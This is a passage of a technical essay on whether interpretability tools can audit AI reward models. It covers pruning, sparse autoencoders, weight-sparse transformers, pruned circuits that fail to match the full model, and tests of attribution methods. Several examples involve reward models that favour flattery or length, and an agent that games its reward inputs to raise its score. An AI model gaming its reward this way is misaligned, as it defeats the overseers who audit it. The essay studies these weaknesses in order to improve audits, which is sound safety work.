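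Borobia and colleagues emphasise that rare features survive pruning better than common ones. When they removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights by magnitude, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, but only 15% of the most common fifth did. They suggest that common features share many weights, so pruning damages them more. If this is right, a reward model's response to something unusual, such as a threat or a particular kind of flattery, might remain visible after pruning, which would be encouraging for audits.

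However, the choice of random seeds might explain a good part of the advantage of rare features. Autoencoders trained on the original and a lightly pruned model with the same seed matched on 50% to 80% of their features, while two trained on the same model with different seeds matched on only 1% to 4%. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as confirmation that they are measuring real effects of pruning. But sharing a seed would normally give both autoencoders the same starting weights, so any feature that barely changed during training would match regardless of what pruning had done. Rare features are the least likely to change, since they seldom activate and so seldom get an update. The shared seed can't explain why Wanda preserves more than magnitude pruning. Comparing autoencoders trained with different seeds on the original and pruned models would show how much of the rare features' advantage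 it explains.

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving features matter more to the model's output. For each model, they switched off the 100 best-preserved and the 100 worst-preserved features one at a time and measured how much the predicted next token changed. The two groups had almost identical effects, never more than 1.2% apart. The researchers conclude that survival doesn't predict causal importance.

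This would be an important warning for anyone reading a pruned model, but the test may not have been able to detect a difference. To switch a feature off, the researchers passed the internal state through the autoencoder and put the reconstruction back into the model. In Gemma 3, the reconstruction missed about 37% of the variation in the internal state. If they compared the result with the output of the untouched model, as their description suggests, most of the measured change could come from this error, which is the same whichever feature is off. Only 64 of 9,216 features are active at a time, so switching one off usually changes nothing. The effects in Gemma 3 agreed to within 0.1%, as one would expect if the reconstruction error were much larger than the effect of switching off any one feature. Comparing each result with the output of a reconstruction that leaves every feature on would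 fix this problem.

An autoencoder can reconstruct a pruned model's internal states well even when the model can hardly predict text any more. After Wanda had removed half of Gemma 3's weights, an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the original model missed only 2.4% of the variation in the pruned model's internal states, compared with 1.1% before pruning. Borobia and colleagues recommend such autoencoders as still usable, but the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, had risen from 64 to 34,020.

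None of this tests whether pruning makes explanations more faithful. A direct test would compare a dense reward model with a pruned copy that predicts preferences equally well. The auditor would rank the inputs or internal features of each model with the same attribution method, remove them in order, and measure how well the ranking predicts the change in the score. Equal accuracy doesn't ensure a fair comparison, because pruning may also have left a simpler function that is easier to explain with any method. Fine-tuning the dense model to reproduce the pruned model's scores would help separate the effect of sparse weights from the effect of a simpler function, since both networks would then compute nearly the same function and differ mainly in their connections.

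## Weight-sparse transformers and the faithfulness of their circuits

A sparse input layer doesn't help an auditor find features such as flattery, which a text reward model represents only in its internal units. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights throughout the network are zero, so that each internal unit has only a few connections. They then looked for the small group of units behind each of several simple behaviours.

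The method involves two masks, which are easy to confuse. Training produces the first, which records which weights exist. This mask is a fact about the model, which computes with only those connections. Pruning the model for a single task produces the second mask, which records which units were kept. The second mask is only a hypothesis about how the full model does the task, and it can be wrong even if the pruned network does the task perfectly.

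### Training with most weights at zero

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, keeps a list of numbers for every token in the text, and each entry in the list is called a residual channel. Attention layers copy information from the channels of earlier tokens to those of later ones, while MLP layers, which consist of neurons, compute new values from the channels of one token at a time. Most of Gao and colleagues' models have eight layers and 2,048 channels, and they learn to predict the next token of Python code.

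Training is standard except that, after every update, only the largest weights in each matrix are kept and the rest are set to zero. The share kept falls from 100% to the target over the first half of training. Zeroed weights still get gradients, so a connection can return if an update makes its weight large enough. Unlike SET, the method adds no connections at random, but it leaves every neuron and attention channel with at least four connections to stop units from dying. Gao and colleagues suspect that this rule preserves some neurons that training would otherwise have discarded, so a few of the surviving connections may be due to the rule rather than the data.

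### Pruning for one task

The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. They then searched for the smallest set of units that can do each task:

1. Give every unit an on-off switch. The units are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer takes a value from a residual channel or adds one to it.
2. When a switch is off, freeze the unit at its average value over the training data, whatever the prompt. This is mean ablation. (Zero ablation sets the unit to 0.)
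3. Use gradient descent on the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each unit that stays on. A switch jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful slope, so the program borrows the slope of a smooth curve.
4. Find the number of units at which the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

Gao and colleagues use an intensive search, tuning its settings with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. Pruned models are also often badly calibrated, so the researchers rescale and shift the models' final outputs, though they admit this step may not be justified in general.

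### How one model closes a string

A Python string that opens with a single quotation mark has to close with one, and likewise for double marks. Gao and colleagues traced how one of their models chooses the right mark:

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer produce two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark and acts as a detector. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
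2. A later attention layer uses the detector as its "key", which sets how strongly later tokens draw on this position. It uses the type signal as its "value", which is the information that gets copied.
3. At the end of the string, the model sends out a constant "query". The product of query and key is high at the opening mark and low elsewhere, so the layer copies the type from there and ignores the words in between.
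4. If the copied value is positive, the model predicts a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

Step 3 works because attention gives each position a share of the total proportional to the exponential of its product. If the product is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other tokens, the opening mark gets $e^5/(e^5+10)$, or 94%.

The circuit has 12 units and nine connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the other 32 are of no use for this task. The count of 41 comes from the training mask, and anyone can check it in the weights, but the claim that only nine matter for this task comes from pruning.

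### The evidence for the circuits

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model that predicts code about equally well. At any given task loss, the circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller on average.

They also tested whether the circuits were sufficient and necessary for the task. When they froze every unit outside a circuit at its average, the circuit still did the task. When they froze only the units in the circuit, performance collapsed. On this basis, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the string-closing connections as both sufficient and necessary.

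A circuit can pass both tests and still work differently from the model it came from. The necessity test shows that the full model needs these units, but it might need them for something other than the role shown in the diagram. The sufficiency test shows that the units can do the task when everything else is frozen, which is not how the model normally runs.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is a lenient test. Causal scrubbing is stricter. It requires that a circuit still work when each supposedly irrelevant unit's value is replaced with its value on some other input, and that any two values with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. In early experiments, even the first requirement was much harder to meet than mean ablation, and they accept that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard.

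The paper's best evidence comes from a different task, in which the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The circuit implies that the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. If that's right, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. An unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a flat list with too many. Both errors occurred in the unpruned model, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Pruning can't have caused these errors, since none of these models had been pruned.

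An auditor should ask for this kind of evidence, but producing it took a lot of work. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted, and chose those three because they looked simple. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts left out of the researchers' description add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without knowing the task in advance, and an auditor looking for an unexpected dependence in a reward model wouldn't have that knowledge.

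### What sparsity costs

Removing weights from a model of a given size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improves both. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because their scattered nonzero weights don't fit the dense blocks of numbers that the hardware multiplies fastest. An H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose circuits. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to build frontier models this way. They hope mainly for a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language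 model from 2020. Developers usually build a text reward model from a pretrained language model, so a sparse reward model would normally require training a sparse language model first.

One way around this is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between them. A bridge is a pair of simple maps, one from the dense model's internal state to the sparse model's and one back. Training aims to make a computation that starts in one model and finishes in the other give the same predictions as the dense model. In a test with strings, the researchers found a channel in the sparse model for the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of a single mark rose steeply. A similar test with a channel that marks lines ending in a colon had a weaker effect.

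Bridges might let an auditor study an existing dense reward model, perhaps on a narrow set of cases. However, the training mask then describes only the sparse partner, so the dense model may have a path from a feature to the score even if the partner has none.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a dense weight matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices, instead of training a sparse model. Each unit between $A$ and $B$ therefore has few connections on either side. The method needed less than 1% of the data that competing methods needed for equally accurate replacements, and it worked on single matrices in a model with 27 billion parameters. At equal accuracy, its circuits needed fewer connections to pass the same sufficiency and necessity tests. The zeros are again in the replacement and not in $W$, so they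 don't guarantee anything about the original model.

### Circuits for things the model doesn't do

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The result mostly held. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was less. The circuits also looked interpretable, but they failed in four ways when Drori checked them against the full models.

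The most striking failure involved a nonsense task. In the ordinary task, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, neither of which makes sense there. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy. The nonsense task was harder, since the ordinary one needed only about ten units, but 30 is still very few. Because pruning can find a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, an auditor has little reason to trust the circuits it finds for other behaviours.

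In the ordinary pronoun task, pruning removed a step of the computation. The full model has an attention head that attends mainly to the name when it predicts the pronoun. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to every token. This still works because pruning kept only value channels that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else, so the head still copies information about the name. Someone reading this circuit would miss how the full model finds the name.

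Pruning also changed the roles of some units. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements after pruning, but its value in the full model didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question. An auditor who labelled these units by watching the pruned model would have mislabelled them in the full one.

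The last failure is the most relevant to reward models. The task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right answer is "him". Two rules give that answer:

- Use the pronoun that fits the first name.
- Use the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name.

The rules always agree when the two names have different genders, as they did in every prompt used for pruning. They disagree when the names have the same gender, and then only the first rule is right. On these same-gender prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun a mean probability of 0.81, so it must mostly have been using something like the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, so they had implemented the second rule.

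The same thing could happen in an audit. Suppose accurate answers are also the longer ones in every pair an auditor uses for pruning. A reward model that scores length might yield a circuit that detects accuracy, and the auditor would approve the model. The reverse could happen too. The auditor can guard against this as Drori did, by running the full model on cases where the two explanations predict different scores. The auditor has to think of the alternative explanation to run this test, but doesn't need a circuit.

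### How deleting units can create a circuit

Pruning looks like a way to uncover something that was already there. But removing a unit also changes the computation, and a search over thousands of units can find removals that build a new one. In a minimal example, two units push the model towards "is" (positive numbers) or "when" (negative numbers):

| | Unit A | Unit B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
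| Male name | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Female name | −3 | +3 | 0 |

The full model has no preference between the two words, whatever the name. Deleting unit B leaves a model that solves the nonsense task. The circuit looks convincing because unit A does respond to names in this way, but in the full model unit A's effect never reaches the output. In the earlier example with $x_2$, cancelling connections only looked like a dependence, whereas here pruning creates one. The subnetworks that Ramanujan and colleagues found in random weights are an extreme case of this.

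Layer normalisation makes such tricks easier. A transformer divides its list of channel values by their overall size before each layer and again before the final output. Suppose that, just before the last normalisation, the part of the list that favours the right answer has size 1 and everything else, at right angles to it, has size 10. After normalisation, the useful part makes up $1/\sqrt{1+100}$, or about 10%, of the total. If pruning shrinks everything else to size 1, the useful part makes up $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71%, which is about seven times as much, although pruning added nothing to it. A few units that contribute only weakly in the full model can therefore determine the answer in the pruned one.

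Drori found signs of this. The values before the final normalisation were smaller in the pruned models, so the normalisation amplified them more. When Drori forced the pruned models to use the full model's scaling factors, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. On the two-name task, circuits from the larger model then generalised better to same-gender prompts, but those from a smaller model generalised worse. Fixing the scale therefore prevents pruned models from lowering their loss through extra amplification, but they can still lower it in other ways that are unfaithful to the full model.

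The results don't transfer directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori used zero ablation. Zero ablation gave smaller circuits, which seemed to be an advantage at the time, but Drori now thinks that mean ablation might have been more faithful, even though it requires about 100 units for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, had already found a similar problem in ordinary transformers, where scores for circuits depend heavily on seemingly minor details of the ablation.

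Mean ablation doesn't rule out the problem, though. If male and female names are equally common, unit B's average is 0, so freezing it there has the same effect as deleting it. Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because moving a model away from its normal internal states should hurt its performance much more often than help. That's probably true of a typical ablation, but pruning searches for the unusual ones that help, over hundreds of runs.

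Drori traces the problem to the pruning step, which the experiments show can produce unfaithful circuits. They have little bearing on whether sparse training is a good idea. The 16-fold difference concerns the training mask, but Gao and colleagues measured it by pruning. If pruning exploits some freedom in sparse models that it lacks in dense ones, or the reverse, a more faithful method could change the ratio. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with such a method.

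### Random and adversarial ablations

In the discussion of Drori's post, a researcher who works on splitting models into parts proposed a remedy. Pruning normally tests a circuit in one condition only, with every other unit removed. The circuit should also have to work when some of the other units are still there. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, used random ablations of this kind to split up a network's weights. In the example with two units, let $m$ be the fraction of unit B that remains. For a male name, the preference for "is" becomes

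$$3 - 3m.$$

Complete removal ($m=0$) gives 3. Random values of $m$ between 0 and 1 give 1.5 on average, so the false circuit looks weaker, but its result is still in the right direction. An adversary picks the most damaging value, $m=1$, which gives 0 and shows that the circuit is false. Setting every $m$ to 1 restores the full model, so a good enough adversary will expose any circuit for a task that the full model can't do.

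Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried all three conditions on a dense language model with 67 million parameters. They first split its weight matrices into about 10,000 simple pieces that are in use, and then looked for the pieces that predict "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The next table shows the probability from two circuits, the first pruned with complete removal and the second with random and adversarial ablations:

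| Pieces in the circuit | All others removed | Others removed at random | Others removed adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces do very well on the ordinary sufficiency test, and they even predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But they do better than the model they are supposed to explain, which should have been a warning, and they fail completely under adversarial ablation. Pruning with random ablations alone did not prevent this failure in a 14-piece circuit from Bushnaq and colleagues, which also fell below 0.0005.

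However, the small circuit's pieces correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of the large one, where one pathway carries the information that a princess is female and another responds to the verb "lost". The small circuit leaves out the parts that suppress the other possible answers. An auditor could reasonably use the six pieces as a lead, but not as a list of everything the prediction depends on. For a reward model, the missing pieces might include the penalty that stops flattering responses from scoring highest.

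In adversarial ablation, a strong enough adversary can break even a good circuit by adding together many tiny effects that never align in practice. One precaution is to make the adversary choose a single set of ablations for a whole batch of text, so that it can't tailor them to each prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues also measured how far the predictions of their whole decomposition strayed from the original model's as the adversary got more optimisation steps. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough, but suggest requiring it for the ablations and inputs that someone would realistically use.

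The drawback is size, because a circuit of 150 pieces for one pronoun is much less readable than one of six. The larger circuit is also still incomplete, since the adversary lowers its probability to 0.443. Small circuits for language models may look so simple partly because pruning leaves out most of the computation.

Another check is to test the circuit on difficult inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which three published circuits differ most from the full model, and found that two of the circuits failed to behave like it. Drori's same-gender prompts are a simple version of this check. An auditor should vary the ablations to test whether the circuit is complete on one prompt, and also vary the prompts to test whether it follows the same rule as the model.

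### What the training mask guarantees

None of this affects the zeros that training left in place, because they can be found without a search. But in a transformer, normalisation weakens the no-path guarantee, because a channel with no other path to the output can still change how much the other channels count. Gao and colleagues also added a dense table that connects the latest token directly to every possible next token, so that the sparse part of the model doesn't have to memorise common pairs of tokens. An auditor who traced only the sparse weights would miss this route.

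The mask also doesn't show what the surviving connections are for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study this without extracting circuits. They set one weight to zero, leave the rest of the model intact, and record where in a large body of text its predictions change most. A language model uses those places to write up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters, and the researchers test every guess.

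Let $\Delta$ be the increase in the model's average loss when the weight is missing everywhere. For a guess $f$, they restore the weight only where $f$ is true and call the remaining increase $\Delta_f$. Then they restore it only where $f$ is false and call the remaining increase $\Delta_{\neg f}$. The two scores are

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_{\neg f}}{\Delta}.$$

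A good guess has a recovery near 1, because restoring the weight on the tokens where the guess is true repairs the damage, and an inverse near 0, because restoring it on the other tokens repairs nothing. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 minus inverse, and a weight passes if its best guess scores at least 0.75. A guess may be true for at most half of the tokens, which excludes guesses like "always". A guess that is true at random for a fraction $p$ of the tokens has a recovery of about $p$ and an inverse of about $1-p$, so its expected score is about $p$, which is at most 0.5.

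One weight in Gao and colleagues' code model shows the method at its best. Removing it raises the loss by 0.00042 per token. The highest-scoring guess is that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from", the words that begin a Python import statement. Restoring the weight only at those words returns the loss to normal (a recovery of 100%), and restoring it everywhere else has no effect (an inverse of 0%), so the guess scores 1.

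Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the test to samples of nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models. The table gives the percentage that passed on the text used to write the guesses, on one new sample of text, and reliably across ten new samples:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples ("robust") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
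| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns. The upper end may refer to weights with a large effect on the loss, since the introduction gives up to 20 to 30% for those. The robust rates are better to quote because they count only explanations that keep working on fresh text. By that standard, about 10 to 15% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have a short explanation, and almost none do in the dense ones. The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because both were trained on the same stories.

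The four models ranked in the same order with every threshold and every guess-writing language model tested. The percentages are less reliable. Changing the language model that writes the guesses moved them by up to 30 points, so they partly measure how good that model is at guessing. They also depend on which tokens a guess can refer to. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when a guess could refer only to the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. It scored 0.83 when the guess could also refer to the previous eight tokens. Some weights that failed may have a simple role that the functions can't express, such as responding to any mention of a person.

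This test avoids most of the trouble with pruning because it removes only one weight at a time. There are no combinations of removals to search through, and the rest of the model runs almost normally. The test could also reveal detail that is lost when a whole neuron gets a single label. For example, a neuron in the code model that seemed to respond to numbers turned out to have separate input weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. However, a passing score shows when a weight matters but not what it does in those cases.

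A similar procedure could work on a sparse text reward model. An auditor would remove a weight, find the answers whose scores change most, describe those answers, and test the description on new ones. But this would miss weights that can substitute for each other. If either of two weights is enough to make the model reward flattery, removing only one changes nothing, so both seem unimportant. Testing pairs would catch this, but even 10,000 nonzero weights form about 50 million pairs.

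## Tests of attribution methods applied to surviving connections

A feature attribution method assigns each input a share of a model's output. Researchers have devised many tests for these methods, and several popular methods have failed. Most of the tests were devised for heat maps that highlight the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision. An auditor who ranks a reward model's inputs by their surviving connections is also using an attribution method, so the same tests should be applied to the ranking.

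Such a ranking combines two claims. One is that inputs with no path to the score can't affect it, which follows from the no-path guarantee. The other is that inputs with more or stronger connections affect the score more, which is not always true, as the example with cancelling connections shows. Nobody designed the tests to separate these claims, so the auditor has to work out which one a failed test counts against.

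### Randomising the weights

Some attribution methods produce heat maps that look much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether explanations depend on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back to the input, and compared the explanation at each stage with the original.

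Plain gradients changed when layers were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing gradients back through the network, hardly changed even when every layer was random. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a line from a blank input to the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of their values lost their relation to the original map almost immediately.

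Connection counts and neuron strength would fail this test. Both depend only on the first layer, so they stay the same until the randomisation reaches it, and even then connection counts change only if the tester also redraws the mask. In the cancelling example, changing the minus sign between the two $x_2$ terms to a plus raises the slope for $x_2$ from 0 to 6 but leaves its neuron strength at 6. Reversing the sign of every output weight makes the reward model rank the worst behaviour above the best without changing which connections it has.

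However, an explanation shouldn't always change when weights are randomised. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) splits a network into early layers $\phi$ and later layers $g$. If an input doesn't affect $\phi(x)$, it doesn't affect $g(\phi(x))$ either, whatever the weights in $g$. A faithful explanation should therefore give that input a zero both before and after randomising the weights in $g$. An empty column in a mask is the clearest case, so zeros that survive the test don't count against the wiring. An unchanged order among the connected inputs can count against it, because their effects do change when the later weights change.

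Passing the test is also weak evidence. Binder and colleagues prove that pure noise does very well on it, since two unrelated noise maps have almost nothing in common. They also find that guided backpropagation, which does poorly under randomisation, predicts the effect of hiding parts of an image better than gradients do. A more useful version of the test for reward models would measure how much each input affects the score at every stage of the randomisation, and check whether the attribution method's ranking of the inputs changes to match.

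Random networks are also a useful control for text reward models, where the auditor has to look for features inside the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to trained language models and to copies with random weights. In many settings, the autoencoders for trained and random models scored similarly on how well they reconstructed the model's internal states and how well automatic descriptions fitted their features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, argues that researchers should test every interpretation against explicit alternatives. An auditor can easily build one such alternative for a weight-sparse reward model by keeping the mask and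 drawing new random weights.

### Shuffling the preferences

In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its explanations with those from the original network. Gradients changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the digit was now unrelated to its label.

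This test suits masks better because it includes the training that produced them. For R2N's reward model, it would run as follows:

1. Record a fixed set of comparisons between clips. (An agent that kept learning from shuffled preferences would produce different clips.)
2. Replace each label with a coin flip.
3. Train the reward model until it fits the new labels.
4. Compare the number of connections at the real inputs and at the planted noise.

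If coin flips replace the preference labels, the cheetah's speed can't predict them, so it should keep no more connections than the noise inputs. If it still keeps more, its connections reflect something other than preferences, such as a larger variance, which RigL favours. QuickSelection would fail this test by design because it never uses labels. Su and colleagues used random labels in their pruning experiments, but they measured the retrained network's accuracy, which doesn't show whether the same inputs kept their connections.

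Masks differ between runs even when the labels are the same, so the auditor should train several models on the true labels and several on shuffled ones. The wiring fails the test if masks from the two groups are as similar to each other as masks within the true-label group are.

A mask can also stay the same for a good reason. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that the digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so explanations of a trained network and a random one might both correctly highlight it. They built tasks in which the explanations should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

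The same idea would give a cleaner test of reward models than planted noise does. Two simulated teachers could judge the same cheetah clips, one preferring speed and the other a level body. If connections reflect preferences, they should shift from the speed input to the body-angle input when the second teacher replaces the first. The scale of the inputs and the correlations between them could not explain the shift, because the clips are identical.

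### Removing inputs and retraining

Erasing the highest-ranked inputs can be a misleading test of a ranking, since a model may do worse on damaged inputs merely because they differ from its training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a trained network's accuracy fell from 77% to 0.5%. A new network trained on equally damaged photographs reached 64%, so most of the information was still there.

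The ROAR ("remove and retrain") test replaces the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in both the training and the test images. It then trains five new networks from scratch and compares the fall in accuracy with the fall from removing random pixels. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice. Two other methods did much better. Both combine explanations of many noisy copies of an image, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance.

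On a small reward model, the tester would remove the most connected inputs from every clip, retrain, and measure how well the new model predicts preferences. If its predictions were no worse than after removing the same number of inputs at random, that would be evidence against the ranking by connections. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes one weakness of this test, a bias towards blurry heat maps. A ranking by connections avoids this bias because a list of named variables can't be blurry.

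Retraining can make tests of sparse models misleading, because the new model may start using inputs that the original ignored. Hooker and colleagues warn that the tester must hide those inputs before retraining. For example, the toy-box model that uses only the camera's estimate has a loss of 0.59. If the tester removes the camera and retrains, the new model switches to the true count and the loss falls to 0.50, so the camera seems worthless even though the original score depended only on its estimate. If the tester hides the true count first, removing the camera raises the loss to 1.5. This precaution may be impossible with R2N because few inputs lose all their connections, so the retrained model can turn to inputs that the original barely used.

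Even with that precaution, ROAR measures the information in the data more than the workings of one model, as do the new classifiers in feature-selection studies. Hooker and colleagues illustrate their method with 16 artificial inputs, four of which contain a signal that determines the label. All 16 contain the same random noise in different amounts. Removing the 12 inputs without a signal quickly reduces the accuracy of a trained linear model, but a retrained model loses none. Hooker and colleagues treat the first model's loss as a false sign that those inputs matter.

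But the best linear model uses those 12 inputs to help estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four, so its weights on the 12 are not zero. The retrained model subtracts the disturbance differently, using only the four remaining inputs. An auditor should prefer the result without retraining, because an agent that could change any of the 12 inputs could change the score.

### Scrambling inputs without retraining

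An auditor who wants to know what a finished reward model depends on has to leave its weights unchanged. The usual method is to shuffle one input's values across examples, as Fisher and colleagues do. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) tested this method on simulated data with ten inputs whose true effects they had chosen, two of which had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Shuffling ranked the inputs correctly in linear models, but in neural networks and random forests it ranked the two correlated inputs above three others with the same effect, and often above an input whose effect was 20% larger.

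Hooker and Mentch argue that shuffling correlated inputs separately gives misleading results because it forces the model to extrapolate. The shuffling creates combinations that don't occur in the data, such as pregnant men, and a flexible model's output for them is largely arbitrary. Hooker and Mentch recommend refitting the model without the input being tested, or shuffling that input only among examples that are otherwise similar.

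For a reward model, though, arbitrary outputs may be what the auditor is looking for. Suppose a robot has two thermometers that always agree in the recorded clips, and its score includes $10t_1 - 10t_2$, so the two terms cancel. If both readings have a variance of 1, shuffling $t_1$ alone produces a mean squared change in the score of 200, while shuffling the two together changes nothing. A robot that learned to warm only the first thermometer would gain ten points per degree, so the 200 matters to the auditor even though a statistician could fairly call it an artefact. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ were instead two copies of the same reading, which no robot could separate, the 200 would be a false alarm.

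Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose several ways to keep the shuffled data realistic. One is to convert the inputs to a normal distribution, predict each input from the others, and shuffle only the part that the prediction misses. This leaves nothing to shuffle for the two thermometers, so both get an importance of zero, however large their weights. They also note that with unrestricted shuffling, the average squared change is zero only if the model doesn't depend on the input. An auditor can therefore use unrestricted shuffling to find dependencies, and restricted shuffling to see which ones matter in familiar conditions.

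Neither method tests values outside the recording, so shuffling the recorded temperatures would miss the toy-room robot's response to heat above 35 degrees. The connections help here, because a path from temperature gives the auditor a reason to try higher values.

When a test replaces an input with a fixed value, the result depends on which value is chosen. In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), different replacement values changed the ranking of six attribution methods. In the robot's case, replacing loudness with its average would have no effect on a clip of average loudness, but replacing it with zero would raise the clip's score.

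### When attributions do no better than guessing

The most general result against attribution methods comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have. (SHAP averages the effect of adding an input over all the orders in which inputs could be added.) Completeness means that the attributions $\phi_j$ for an example $x$ add up to the difference between its output and the average output over a baseline set of examples:

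$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside that neighbourhood and consist of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption when the chosen behaviour is piecewise linear.

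Now take any two behaviours near the example, such as "the score ignores temperature" and "the score falls as temperature rises", and any rule for choosing between them from the attribution. Let the rule's sensitivity be its lowest probability of detecting the fall, over all models in which the score falls. Let its specificity be its lowest probability of correctly reporting no effect, over all models that ignore temperature. Then

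$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule beats guessing.

The proof constructs models with the chosen behaviour and any chosen attribution. For example, suppose the room is at 20 degrees, the baseline is 10 degrees, and temperature contributes $5 - |T - 15|$ to the score. The contribution is 0 at both temperatures, so completeness requires temperature's attribution to be zero, as it would be in a model that ignores temperature, even though each degree above 20 lowers the score by one point.

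The theorem describes the worst case over all models in the class, and training may rarely produce such awkward functions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on five datasets of ordinary measurements and three of images. They used each method to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the ordinary measurements, but not on images. The theorem doesn't rule out the better results for gradients, because gradients aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that gradients detect sensitivity perfectly in a small enough neighbourhood.

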